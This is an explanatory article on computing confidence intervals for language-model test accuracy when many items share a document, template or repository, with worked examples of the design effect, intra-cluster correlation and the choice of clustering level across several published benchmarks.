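# Confidence intervals for language model accuracy when test items come from the same documents

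## What a confidence interval says about a test score

A confidence interval is a range around a measured value, such as a test score, that indicates how far the measurement may be from the true value because of chance. Suppose a language model answers 20 questions on each of 10 documents and gets 164 of the 200 right, or 82%. Another 200 questions would almost certainly have produced a slightly different score, perhaps 79% or 84%, so a careful researcher reports a 95% confidence interval with the 82%. The usual formula gives an interval of roughly 77% to 87%. That range is probably too narrow for this test, because the formula assumes 200 unrelated questions, and these came in groups of 20 about the same document.

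An item is one test case, here a question, scored 1 if the model gets it right and 0 if not. A document is a text that several items come from, such as a transcript, a reading passage, or a contract. A source is the larger collection that the documents belong to. For example, the Congressional Record, the official record of debates in the US Congress, is a source, and the transcript of one day's sitting is a document.

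### Items as a sample

The score on these 200 items matters mainly as evidence of how the model would do on other questions of the same kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to test statistics from the AI company Anthropic, assumes that the questions in a test are a random draw from an unseen, infinite "super-population" of questions. The true score is then the model's average over the whole super-population, and 82% is an estimate of it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has since adopted a similar view. Its *New Report*, a notice from February 2026, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", performance on the questions in the test, from "generalized accuracy", performance across the broader set of similar questions.

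Treating the test items as a sample from a super-population is a generous assumption for most tests. Test writers pick questions that seem good or are easy to mark, and nobody has a list of all possible questions to draw from. But without some wider population, an interval would have little uncertainty to measure. If only the 200 items mattered and the model gave the same answers every time, its accuracy would be exactly 82%.

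Models often give different answers when asked the same question again, which adds a second source of chance to the score. Miller therefore splits the score on each question into the average the model would get if it answered that question many times and the chance deviation of its actual answer from that average. If a model gets a question right seven times in ten, its average there is 0.7, and a single right answer scores 0.7 plus a deviation of 0.3. The total score can vary because different questions would have different averages and because a rerun of the same questions would produce different deviations.

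The standard error measures the size of the wobble. It is the estimated standard deviation of the score over repeated samples, that is, over many imaginary tests of the same size and kind. For right-or-wrong items, with p for the share of right answers and n for the number of items, the formula is short:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

With p = 0.82 and n = 200 this comes to 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points. Because n sits under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many items. (Where items can earn partial credit, the formula tends to give too large a figure, and Miller computes the standard error from the observed spread of the scores instead.)

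The central limit theorem implies that the average of many independent draws closely follows a bell curve, even when each draw can only be 0 or 1. About 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre, so the 95% interval is p plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Here that is 82% plus or minus 5.3 points, or 76.7% to 87.3%. This is the simple binomial interval, named after the binomial distribution, which describes the number of successes in a fixed number of independent tries.

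### What the 95% refers to

The statistician Jerzy Neyman, who introduced confidence intervals in 1934, meant the percentage to describe how often, over the long run, the procedure produces an interval that contains the true value. The 95% is therefore not the probability that the model's true accuracy lies between 76.7% and 87.3%.

If the true accuracy is 80% and many researchers each draw their own 200 independent items, about 95 in 100 of them will count between 149 and 171 right answers. If each computes a 95% confidence interval from their own count, about 95 in 100 of those intervals will contain 80%. The others will miss it, for example because the researcher drew an unusually easy set, and the researcher can't tell from their own data that this has happened.

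An interval's coverage is the share of repeated samples in which it contains the true value. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage, and one with only 80% is too narrow, badly centred, or both. Statisticians can't check coverage directly on a real test because the true value is unknown. They check it by simulation, or by drawing many small tests from a large pool of items whose overall score they already have.

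Even people with training often misinterpret confidence intervals. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, from students to statisticians and teachers of methodology, and found misunderstandings in all groups. Many participants thought a confidence interval was a range that probably contains the true value, and many thought it predicted future results.

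Reading a 95% confidence interval as a forecast of a second study's estimate overstates what the interval can do, even under ideal conditions. When two independent studies measure the same quantity with equal standard errors, the first study's 95% interval contains the second study's estimate only 83% of the time (Greenland et al., 2016, *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*). The figure is below 95% because the second estimate has its own sampling error, which the first interval doesn't account for.

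Greenland and colleagues also note that the 95% figure holds only if all the assumptions behind the calculation are correct. The binomial interval assumes that the sample is large enough and that the items are independent.

### A large enough sample

The bell curve approximation is poor for small tests and for scores near 0% or 100%. When a model gets every item right, the formula gives a standard error of zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, even though a model that gets 20 out of 20 items right could still miss others. When the score is slightly below 100%, the interval can extend past 100%. For 197 right answers out of 200, the upper limit is 100.2%.

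In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) used simulated tests to measure how often confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT) contain the true accuracy. They drew true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1 and generated thousands of sets of right-or-wrong answers from them. With 100 independent items, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and the percentage was lower for smaller tests. Bowyer et al. recommend other intervals for tests this small, such as the Wilson interval, which stays between 0% and 100% and keeps a sensible width when the measured accuracy is near either limit.

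This assumption makes little difference in the example. The Wilson interval for 164 out of 200 runs from 76.1% to 86.7%, so both ends move by about half a point. The other assumption can cause a much larger error if it fails.

### Why items from one document go together

Two items are independent if, once the overall accuracy is known, the result on one doesn't help predict the result on the other. Items about the same document usually aren't independent. If a speech recogniser garbled a transcript, all 20 questions about it become harder. Questions about a very long document, or one full of legal language, are also harder, while a short, plain text makes all its questions easier. A model that misses the first five questions on a transcript is therefore more likely to miss the sixth than its overall accuracy suggests.

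The score depends on which documents happen to be sampled as well as which questions, and ten documents is a small sample. Suppose one in ten transcripts in the source is garbled, and the model gets 85% of the questions right on a clean transcript and 45% on a garbled one. Its true accuracy over the source is 81%. A random sample of ten transcripts will contain no garbled ones about 35% of the time, and three or more about 7% of the time. Each garbled transcript in the sample lowers the score by four points. Asking 100 questions per transcript instead of 20 would not reduce this variation, although n would grow fivefold and the binomial interval would shrink to less than half its width.

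Drawing several items from the same document is a problem only when the model's accuracy differs between documents. If the model were equally good on every document in the source, 200 items from ten documents would give as precise a score as 200 items from 200 documents. How much accuracy differs between documents should be measured for each test and each model.

When test items share sources, an ordinary 95% confidence interval can contain the true score far less than 95% of the time. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems in which each template, like a document, yields many related items. Qiu had a small open model answer a large pool of these problems, then drew 1,000 tests of 100 problems each in several ways and compared every interval with the score on the whole pool. When the 100 problems came from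 100 different templates, the ordinary 95% interval contained the pool score in 99% of the draws. Coverage exceeded 95% because each draw used a good part of a limited pool, which makes scores vary less between draws. When the problems came from 10 templates, with ten variants each, coverage fell to 51%.

The intervals were about 13.5 points wide in both cases, even though the standard deviation of the scores rose from 2.7 points to 9.2. The formula uses only the item scores and their number, so it did not account for this change. A reader who saw only the published interval could not have told which test gave more stable scores.

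### Which tests have this structure

A cluster is a group of items whose scores may be correlated. Here a cluster is usually the items from one document, but it can also be items that share a question, a template or a body of code.

Reading comprehension tests are the classic case of clustered questions. Miller lists DROP, QuAC, RACE and SQuAD, which all have several questions about each passage. He also lists MGSM, which has the same maths questions in many languages. A question that is hard in Bengali is probably hard in German too, so the translations of one question form a cluster. CUAD, a test of contract understanding, has 510 labelled contracts, and scoring several answers per contract also produces clusters.

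Tests of long inputs often reuse their material because long documents take a lot of work to prepare. *ATLAS* (2026), a collection of such tests, includes two, MRCR and AA-LCR, in which several items share one base text, and it computes the intervals for those two differently from the rest. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, come from a dozen software repositories. Test makers also create clusters when they expand a small set of items by rewriting them. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents break EU law, produced its requests by varying a much smaller number of originals.

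*TimeStampEval* (McCammon, 2025) tested whether models can find a quoted passage in a transcript of a congressional sitting and return the passage's exact start and end times. One experiment used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on ten transcripts from the House and the Senate, with 180 passages from each.

| Test | Items | Clusters | Items per cluster (average) | Counts from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages | 16 | Miller |
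| RACE-H (the high-school part of RACE) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 3 | Miller |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 questions | 10 | Miller |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 12 repositories | 42 | Qiu |
| EU-Agent-Bench | 600 | 60 original requests | 10 | *EU-Agent-Bench* |
| TimeStampEval, ten-transcript experiment | 1,800 | 10 transcripts | 180 | McCammon |

Item counts are a poor guide to how much we can learn from these tests about new material. TimeStampEval has more than three times as many items as SWE-bench Verified but fewer clusters. RACE-H has about a third as many items as DROP but nearly twice as many passages.

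McCammon calls the 95% intervals from the ten-transcript experiment "sentence-set-pooled" and says that they follow Anthropic's statistical guidance. A sentence set is a sampled run of one to ten consecutive sentences for the model to find. McCammon pools the results on all 1,800 sets into a single interval, which is meant to indicate how the model would perform on new transcripts from the Congressional Record.

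## First decide which accuracy the interval should cover

The 82% in the example is the model's accuracy on 200 questions. It is also an estimate of the model's accuracy on other questions about the same ten documents, and a rougher estimate of its accuracy on untested documents. Any of these accuracies can be the target quantity, the one the interval should cover. The score is 82% in each case, but the right interval width differs, so the target has to be chosen before the interval is calculated.

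To tell the targets apart, it helps to imagine someone repeating the test and to ask what they would draw afresh.

### Four possible targets

Sometimes only the exact items matter. A company may run the same 200 questions after every software update to see whether anything has broken. All that can vary then is the model's answers. If the model always gets 149 of the questions right, always gets 21 wrong and is right half the time on the other 30, its average over many runs is 82%, and single runs scatter around that with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. A tester has to run the questions several times to measure this scatter, because one right answer doesn't reveal whether the model was lucky. The documents never change, so there is no reason to cluster on them. (If the tester asks all 20 questions about a document in one conversation, though, an early misreading can spoil the later answers,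 and each conversation becomes a cluster.)

A law firm that wants a model to answer questions about ten long leases cares about the model's accuracy on new questions about those same leases. Repeating the test would mean writing 20 new questions about each lease. Some leases are harder than others, but the same leases would be in every test, so the differences between them add nothing to the uncertainty and the firm doesn't need to cluster on documents.

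Most readers of a published test want to know how accurate the model would be on new documents from the same source. A repeat of the test would therefore draw ten new documents and take 20 questions from each. The interval has to account for chance in the choice of documents, so the tester should cluster by document. Miller's formula for clustered questions suits this target because it assumes that whole clusters are drawn independently.

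Some people hope that a score on one source, such as transcripts from Congress, also holds for others, such as court hearings or company earnings calls. An interval for that broader accuracy treats the sources as the random sample, so the tester should cluster on sources. A test with one source has only one cluster, so no formula can estimate from it how much accuracy differs between sources. The tester can add more sources or give non-statistical reasons to think that court hearings resemble debates in Congress.

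The earlier example, with 85% accuracy on clean transcripts and 45% on garbled ones, shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a test has ten transcripts, one of them garbled, with 20 questions each. The variance of question scores within a transcript averages 0.1395, and the variance of accuracy between transcripts is 0.0144. If repeating the test would mean new questions about the same transcripts, the standard error is √(0.1395/200), or 2.6 points. If the transcripts would be new as well, it is √(0.1395/200 + 0.0144/10), or 4.6 points. The binomial formula gives 2.8 points in both cases.

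| Target | What a repeat of the test would draw | Cluster on | Standard error in the garbled-transcript example |
|---|---|---|---|
| These exact items | The model's answers | Nothing | Depends on how often answers change between runs |
| Further items from these documents | Items | Nothing | 2.6 points |
| New documents from this source | Documents, then items | Document | 4.6 points |
| Other sources | Sources, then documents, then items | Source | Unknown with one source |

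### Why correlation alone doesn't settle it

In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2022, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2023), Abadie, Athey and colleagues argue that, for a plain average, the decision to cluster depends on how the researcher drew the sample, not on whether items from one document tend to be right or wrong together. If the researcher drew single units at random from the whole population, there is no need to cluster, even when units in the same region or document are strongly correlated.

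Two testers could each take 200 questions from a source with 5,000 transcripts and 100 possible questions on each. The first draws ten transcripts and takes 20 questions from each. The second draws 200 questions at random from all 500,000. Questions about the same transcript are equally correlated for both testers. But if the first tester draws a garbled transcript, 20 of the 200 questions come from it. The second tester's scores are in effect independent, because the transcript behind one question gives no information about the transcript behind the next, so the binomial interval is fine.

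The second tester could cluster anyway without much damage, because only about four pairs among the 200 questions would share a transcript. Clustering does more damage when a random sample has many items from every cluster. Suppose the whole source is ten long reports, one of them as hard as a garbled transcript, and a tester draws 2,000 questions at random from all ten. The ordinary standard error is about 0.9 points. A clustered one would be about 3.9 points, because it treats the ten reports as a random sample from a larger set and so includes the differences between them, even though the test covers every report in the source.

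In an earlier version of the paper, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) simulated a similar case, estimating a treatment effect instead of a test score. They created a population of 10 million units in 100 equal clusters, let the effect differ between clusters, and drew about 1% of the units at random, so each sample had roughly 1,000 units from every cluster. Over 10,000 samples, the ordinary 95% intervals contained the true effect about 95% of the time, while the clustered intervals contained it far more often. A tester whose intervals are needlessly wide will miss real differences between models.

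Many tests use more than a tiny share of the available documents, but not all of them. Abadie and colleagues show that if a test includes a share q of the clusters, the right variance is q times the variance with every cluster included, plus (1 − q) times the usual clustered variance. They derive this for treatment effects, but it works for a simple mean too. If the source with the garbled transcripts had only 40 transcripts and the test used ten, q would be 0.25 and the standard error would fall from 4.6 points to 4.2. For the Congressional Record, which has thousands of sittings, the correction is too small to matter.

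Nobody can work out q from the scores, because a file with 200 right-or-wrong marks and ten document labels looks the same whether the source has ten documents or ten thousand. Abadie and colleagues conclude that deciding whether to adjust for clustered sampling requires information from outside the sample. Test makers therefore need to publish how they picked their documents, which many don't do.

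Under an older view, one would cluster by document even when the test includes every document. This view assumes that a process gives each document a random difficulty, and the target is the long-run average of that process. The existing documents are then a sample of what the process might have produced. Miller's infinite super-population is close to this idea. The two views lead to practically the same interval when the test includes ten transcripts out of thousands, and the intervals differ noticeably only when the test includes a large part of the source.

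Which view is right depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone who cares about next year's debates can reasonably argue for clustering even if the test includes every transcript to date, since next year's transcripts aren't in it. But next year's transcripts aren't a random draw from the past, because the recording software and the topics may change. A clustered interval allows for chance in which transcripts were included, but not for change over time.

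### Will anyone use the result beyond these documents?

Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, reduces the issue to whether anyone will apply the classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) to texts outside those from which the labelled data came. A tester can answer this without any statistics. Anglin's example is a set of remarks by therapists, with many remarks from each. If a clinic will only use the classifier on the therapists it already has, it is fine for the classifier to have learned their quirks. If the clinic will use it on other therapists, it should treat the therapists in the data as a sample, both when it splits the data for training and testing and when it computes the interval.

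For most published tests of language models the answer is yes, because few people read a benchmark result to learn only about the ten transcripts it used. But the question doesn't distinguish between new documents from the same source and documents from a different source. Someone who applies a score from congressional transcripts to court hearings would also answer yes, and clustering on transcripts wouldn't account for the change of source.

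The World Bank economist David McKenzie explains Abadie and colleagues' argument in Development Impact's *When should you cluster standard errors?* He adds that the clustered and the ordinary standard error can both be correct for the same data, each for a different target quantity. So a narrow interval can be correct, but it is wrong when the text around it is about new documents.

### The same dispute in psychology

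Psychologists who study language have argued about this since the 1970s. Suppose an experimenter tests whether people recognise verbs more slowly than nouns by showing 20 verbs and 20 nouns to 50 volunteers. The usual analysis treated the volunteers as a sample of people but the 40 words as fixed, as though a repeat of the experiment would always use the same words. In 1973 Herbert Clark called this the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". If the chosen verbs happen to be long, testing more volunteers will only make the experimenter surer of a difference that might not appear with another 40 words. Similarly, asking more questions about the same ten transcripts doesn't show whether the result would hold for another ten.

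Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, summarize Clark's point that words and sentences have idiosyncrasies just as people do, and the analysis has to account for both. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) trace the idea to work by Coleman in 1964. They explain that it applies so widely in language research because no experiment can include every possible word and sentence, so the materials are nearly always a sample.

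The error can be large. In 1976 Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, used simulations to measure how often the usual tests give false positives. In extreme cases the rate was at least ten times what it should be. Clark's remedy, a test that allows for variation in both people and words, was very conservative when words differed little, and would have missed real effects.

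Clark's paper led researchers to run one analysis across people and another across words, and to trust a result if both were significant. Raaijmakers et al. (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, replied that this routine had no basis in Clark's paper and didn't guarantee that a result would hold for other words. They also argued that the routine was often unnecessary, because the traditional analysis across people is correct if the experimenter matches the words across conditions or rotates them so that each appears in every condition.

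A similar reply applies to comparisons between models. Two models that take the same test get the same garbled transcripts, so much of the luck in the choice of transcripts cancels out of the difference between their scores. Some of it may remain, as in an example from Barr and colleagues, where a pet-food maker feeds two recipes to cats and collects 56 measurements from only seven cats. Differences in how much the cats eat overall cancel out, but with so few cats, a few that happen to prefer one recipe can decide the result. Similarly, if one model copes better with garbled transcripts than the other, the comparison still depends on how many of them the sample contains. When only one model's accuracy is measured, there is no second score to cancel the luck, so Clark's objection applies in full.

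The same problem applies to more than words. In *The generalizability crisis*, Yarkoni complains that psychologists routinely treat the people in a study as a sample but seldom treat the materials, tasks or research sites that way, although they clearly mean their conclusions to hold for other materials, tasks and sites. The same complaint applies to a language model test that uses one source and one style of question, and clustering on documents addresses only part of it.

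### Counting items or counting documents

A tester who has chosen new documents as the target still has to decide whether to average over items or over documents. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right on one document and 5 of 10 on another. Its accuracy over all the items is 95 out of 110, or 86.4%. The average of the two documents' accuracies, 90% and 50%, is 70%.

Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The mean over items is the chance that the model gets a randomly chosen question right. It is useful when the number of items per document reflects real demand, for instance at a help desk where long manuals bring in more queries than short ones. The mean over documents is the expected accuracy on a randomly chosen document. It suits a lawyer who uploads one contract at a time and cares about each equally.

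Often the item counts reflect neither. An annotator may have written 100 questions on one passage because it was full of dates and numbers, and 10 on the next because it was late in the day. It is then better to weight the documents by expected use, if it is known. The expected accuracy is 70% if users will ask about both documents equally often, and 86.4% if they will ask about the first one ten times as often.

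Language model tests report the mean over items by default, and Miller's formulas estimate this mean. Researchers face a similar choice when they average a classifier's results over categories. Anglin notes that giving every text equal weight represents the sample better but can let a few large categories dominate the result. A few very long documents can likewise dominate the mean over items.

The two means differ only when a document's accuracy is correlated with its number of items. The gap equals the covariance between item count and accuracy, divided by the average item count. In the two-document case, that is 9 divided by 55, or 16.4 points. If documents with many items are no easier or harder than those with few, the means agree on average, even if the counts are unequal. The two means are identical when every document supplies the same number of items, as in the running example and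 in McCammon's ten-transcript experiment.

Even when every transcript gets 20 questions, the way the tester picks transcripts determines which accuracy the score estimates. If every transcript has the same chance of selection, the score estimates the mean accuracy over transcripts. If the chance is proportional to a transcript's length, the score estimates the mean accuracy over all possible questions, provided that a transcript twice as long would support twice as many questions.

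Giving documents equal weight can make the estimate less precise. In the two-document case, ten questions get half the weight in the 70% figure. With new questions about the same two documents, the mean over items would have a standard error of 3.1 points, and the mean over documents would have one of 8.0. The larger error is a reason to collect more items from the short document rather than to give the lawyer the mean over items, 86.4%.

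### Which level to cluster on

Items often sit in several layers at once. A test sentence belongs to a speech, the speech to a transcript, and the transcript to a year of debates. Scores can be correlated in every layer. The rule that follows from Abadie and colleagues' argument is to cluster on the largest unit that the tester sampled, meaning that the target includes other units of that kind which the test left out. For a target of all debates in a ten-year period, it works out like this:

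- The tester draws transcripts at random from the whole period: cluster on transcript.
- The tester draws three of the ten years, then some transcripts from each: cluster on year.
- The tester takes some transcripts from every one of the ten years: cluster on transcript, since no year is missing.
- The tester uses every transcript and draws a few speeches from each: cluster on speech.

Clustering on transcripts also accounts for correlation within smaller units such as speeches, because a clustered standard error allows for any pattern of correlation within a cluster. If the tester drew transcripts, clustering on speeches does not work, because it treats two speeches from one garbled transcript as independent. Drawing only three years leaves three clusters, which are too few for a useful interval. Spreading the same number of transcripts over all ten years is much better.

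Economists are often advised to "use bigger and more aggregate clusters when possible", up to the point where there are too few clusters. Cameron and Miller's 2015 survey reports this as the consensus, and Abadie and colleagues quote it in the 2017 version of their paper. Abadie and colleagues object that clustering above the level of sampling can make intervals needlessly wide, even in large samples. They are right when the test's maker actually drew documents at random, and the sampling design then determines the level of clustering.

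Few test makers sample at random, however, and when they don't, the older advice has some merit. Suppose someone uses transcripts from ten consecutive sittings because they were easy to download. A debate on one bill can run for days, with the same speakers and vocabulary, so the ten transcripts are more like a sample of two weeks than a sample of ten days. Clustering by day would therefore understate the uncertainty, but clustering by week leaves only two clusters, too few to estimate it reliably. It is better to go back and choose days that are further apart.

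Some groupings cut across each other instead of nesting. Development Impact describes three imaginary referees of the same wage study who demand clustering by village, by industry and by age group, because wages are correlated within each. The answer is to cluster on whatever the researcher sampled. If the researcher sampled villages and then people within them, the right cluster is the village, and the other two requests are unnecessary.

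The same reasoning applies to MGSM's translated maths questions. If the interval should cover accuracy on new questions in the test's ten languages, the questions are the clusters and the languages are a fixed list. If it should also cover other languages, the languages are a second random sample, and clustering on questions alone omits the variation from which languages the test makers chose. Psychology experiments in which every volunteer sees every word have the same structure, and Barr and colleagues describe mixed-effects models that account for both samples in one analysis.

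## Why the binomial interval is too narrow

When a score is meant to apply to new documents, the binomial formula leaves out some of the variance. The missing variance depends on how many items come from each document and how strongly the scores of items from the same document are correlated.

### The variance of a mean of correlated scores

Let σ² be the variance of a single item's score, which is p(1 − p) for right-or-wrong items. The variance of the sum of n scores is the sum of their n individual variances and the covariances of all ordered pairs of different items. (Two scores have a positive covariance if they tend to be above average together.) If the items are independent, every covariance is zero, so the sum has variance nσ² and the mean has variance σ²/n, whose square root is the binomial standard error.

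Now suppose that each document supplies B items and that any two items from one document have correlation ρ. Their covariance is ρσ². Items from different documents still have zero covariance if the tester drew the documents independently. Each of the n items shares its document with B − 1 others, which makes n(B − 1) ordered pairs, so

variance of the mean = [ nσ² + n(B − 1)ρσ² ] / n² = (σ²/n) × [ 1 + ρ(B − 1) ]

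The factor 1 + ρ(B − 1), called the design effect, is the true variance of the score divided by the variance under independence. The statistician Leslie Kish gave this formula in the 1965 textbook *Survey Sampling* for surveys that interview several people in each neighbourhood. The true standard error is the standard error under independence multiplied by the square root of the design effect.

Even a small correlation between items can greatly increase the variance of the score, because there are so many pairs. With ten documents of 20 items, the sum contains 200 variances and 3,800 covariances between items from the same document. If ρ is only 0.05, the covariances add up to 190σ², compared with 200σ² for the variances, so the variance of the score almost doubles.

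The correlation ρ, the intra-cluster correlation, is also the share of the variance in item scores that lies between documents. Each score is the model's accuracy on that document plus the item's deviation from it. Two items from one document share only the document's accuracy, so their covariance is the variance of accuracy between documents. Dividing this by the total variance gives ρ. If the model is equally accurate on every document, ρ is 0 and the binomial formula is right. If it gets everything right on some documents and everything wrong on the rest, ρ is 1, and 20 items from one document give no more information than one. Miller describes the clustered standard error as a "sliding scale" between these two cases.

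### Estimating ρ from ten documents

The 164 right answers in the running example, an invented data set, came from ten documents:

| Document | Right out of 20 | Accuracy (a) | Squared distance from 0.82 | a(1 − a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.0324 | 0 |
| 2 | 19 | 0.95 | 0.0169 | 0.0475 |
| 3 | 19 | 0.95 | 0.0169 | 0.0475 |
| 4 | 18 | 0.90 | 0.0064 | 0.0900 |
| 5 | 18 | 0.90 | 0.0064 | 0.0900 |
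| 6 | 17 | 0.85 | 0.0009 | 0.1275 |
| 7 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.0004 | 0.1600 |
| 8 | 15 | 0.75 | 0.0049 | 0.1875 |
| 9 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.0484 | 0.2400 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.1024 | 0.2500 |
| Total | 164 | | 0.2360 | 1.2400 |

The binomial formula does not use the document column, so its interval would be 76.7% to 87.3% however the 164 correct answers were spread over the ten documents.

Analysis of variance, which Anglin also uses for this purpose, estimates ρ in four steps by comparing the differences between documents with the differences between items in the same document.

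1. Multiply the summed squared distances by the 20 items per document and divide by 9, one less than the number of documents. This is the between-document mean square: 20 × 0.2360 / 9 = 0.5244.
2. Multiply the sum of the last column by 20 and divide by 190, the number of items minus the number of documents. This is the within-document mean square: 20 × 1.24 / 190 = 0.1305.
3. Subtract and divide by 20. Even if the model were equally good on every document, the scores out of 20 would differ by luck, and the two mean squares would then be about equal. Only the excess is evidence of real differences, so the variance of accuracy between documents is (0.5244 − 0.1305) / 20 = 0.0197.
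4. Divide by the total variance: ρ = 0.0197 / (0.0197 + 0.1305) = 0.131.

(If documents happen to differ less than luck alone would make them, step 3 gives a negative number, and testers usually set ρ to zero.)

The design effect is 1 + 0.131 × 19, or about 3.49, so the standard error is about 5.1 points, 1.87 times the binomial one. The effective sample size, which is the number of independent items that would give the same precision, is 200 / 3.49, or about 57. If these estimates are right, the nominal 95% binomial interval would contain the true accuracy in only about 71% of repeated samples.

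Ten documents give a very rough estimate of ρ. The textbook 95% interval for ρ, which assumes that scores follow a bell curve, runs from about 0.04 to 0.39, so the effective sample size could be anything from 24 to 113. The estimate also depends heavily on the two hardest documents. Without them, ρ would be 0.02 and the design effect 1.4, and a tester who had drawn only the other eight would have concluded that clustering hardly mattered.

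### More items cannot replace more documents

With m documents there are mB items, and the effective sample size is

mB / [ 1 + ρ(B − 1) ]

As B increases, the effective sample size approaches m/ρ but never reaches it. In the example, the limit is 10 / 0.131, or about 76 independent items.

| Items per document | Total items | Effective sample size | Binomial standard error | Standard error with ρ = 0.131 |
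|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 33 | 5.4 points | 6.7 points |
| 20 | 200 | 57 | 2.7 points | 5.1 points |
| 100 | 1,000 | 72 | 1.2 points | 4.5 points |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 76 | 0.4 points | 4.4 points |

So adding questions without adding documents makes the binomial interval worse. Spreading the original 200 questions over 20 documents, ten on each, would give an effective sample size of about 92, which is more than any number of questions on ten documents could give.

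The ceiling on the effective sample size is lower when ρ is high. Qiu estimated a ρ of 0.74 between problems from the same template on GSM-Symbolic, the maths test built from templates. At that value, going from five to ten problems per template lowers the standard deviation of the score by only about 2%. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, has 6,690 questions that a program generated from about 120 expert rules. If ρ were 0.9, they would give as much precision as about 133 independent questions.

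With a single cluster, the effective sample size cannot exceed 1/ρ. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models rate the same item ten times. On the VerifyBench data set, the ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones, depending on the model and the prompt. Even for the model with the least correlated ratings on that data set, unlimited ratings would be equivalent to just under two independent ones.

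### Unequal documents and the nine sentences of KinyaMed

The formula needs one value of B, but documents often supply different numbers of items. Anglin, following Kish, calls the average number a reasonable approximation, but it is a poor one when a few documents supply most of the items. In *The Exceedance Design Effect*, Noonan (2026) instead uses a size-weighted average, which is the sum of the squared item counts divided by the total number of items. Noonan notes that the plain average understates the variance whenever ρ is positive.

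Suppose nine documents supply 10 items each and a tenth supplies 110. The plain average is still 20 items per document, but the average weighted by document size is 65. With ρ at 0.131, the weighted average gives a design effect of 9.4, compared with 3.5 from the plain average. The 200 items therefore carry as much information as about 21 independent items, not 57.

The test set in *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) has few clusters, and their sizes are very unequal. Bayizere set out to build a program that sorts patients' messages in Kinyarwanda by urgency. A generator added different greetings, time expressions and closing lines to a small stock of sentences, turning a single sentence about a fever with a rash into 446 rows. The test set has 17,942 rows built from only nine distinct sentences, one of which accounts for half the rows.

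Bayizere argues that the rows amount to only nine observations. If the model treated all versions of a sentence alike (ρ = 1), the effective sample size would be below four, because half the rows come from one sentence. Bayizere didn't estimate ρ, and it may be less than 1, since the model is sensitive to how a sentence is written. In a sample of 200 inputs, putting the text in capitals changed the predicted urgency of 31.5%. The set is too small either way. Bayizere calculates that it takes 710 independent sentences to show reliably that accuracy exceeds 82% when it is really 86%. Even with equal numbers of rows per sentence, nine sentences could provide as much information as 710 independent ones only if ρ were below about 0.012.

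Bayizere's checking software counts sentences instead of rows and reports no result for this set. Bayizere says the argument for counting sentences would be weaker if the generator changed the syntax or content of a message rather than its wrapping.

### Measured correlations

Miller computed clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three published tests. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, 1.10 times on RACE-H and 1.88 times on MGSM. Squaring these ratios gives the design effects, and the average cluster sizes then give a rough ρ for each test:

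| Test | Items per cluster | Ratio of standard errors | Design effect | Implied ρ | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 16.4 | 3.05 | 9.3 | 0.54 | 1,030 |
| RACE-H | 3.3 | 1.10 | 1.2 | 0.09 | 2,890 |
| MGSM | 10 | 1.88 | 3.5 | 0.28 | 710 |

RACE-H has far fewer questions than DROP, but its effective sample size (the number of independent questions that would give the same precision) is nearly three times as large. A 95% binomial interval for DROP would contain the true score only about half the time, because it treats the questions as independent.

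Both cluster size and correlation contribute to the spread. RACE-H, which has three questions per passage, would have a ratio of about 1.5 if it had either as many questions per passage as DROP or DROP's ρ, but not both. DROP has both many questions per passage and a high correlation. Its estimated ρ of 0.54 is probably too high, because the calculation treats all passages as having the same number of questions. If the size-weighted average were 25 questions per passage, for example, ρ would be 0.35.

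MGSM has a lower ρ than DROP, which is a little surprising because each MGSM cluster consists of translations of one question. The models may have been weaker in some languages, which would make scores differ within each cluster.

Measurements from 2026 cover an even wider range. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 20 answers to each prompt and recorded whether each answer named individuals. Its clusters were the same size as those in the invented data set, but its ρ was about twice as high, at 0.258. The resulting design effect was 5.9, so 2,400 answers gave only as much precision as 407 independent ones. Because the study measured naming rather than accuracy and its clusters were prompts, its results are a poor guide to questions about a transcript.

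Correlations are much lower between SWE-bench Verified tasks from the same repository. Among 129 systems that Qiu analysed, the median ρ was 0.034, and it fell to 0.012 after adjustment for task difficulty, so repositories differ largely because some have harder tasks. But ρ also varied between systems, mostly from 0.007 to 0.073. With an average of 42 tasks per repository, those two values imply design effects of about 1.3 and 4 for the same tasks, and unequal repository sizes would raise both.

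A test's effective sample size therefore depends on the model and on what the tester measures. On GSM-Symbolic, Qiu's estimate of ρ fell from 0.74 for single attempts to 0.28 when a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded. Noonan found a similar effect when estimating cutoffs from 1,000 rows of a document collection. The effective sample size was about 217 for the median and about 621 for the 95th percentile.

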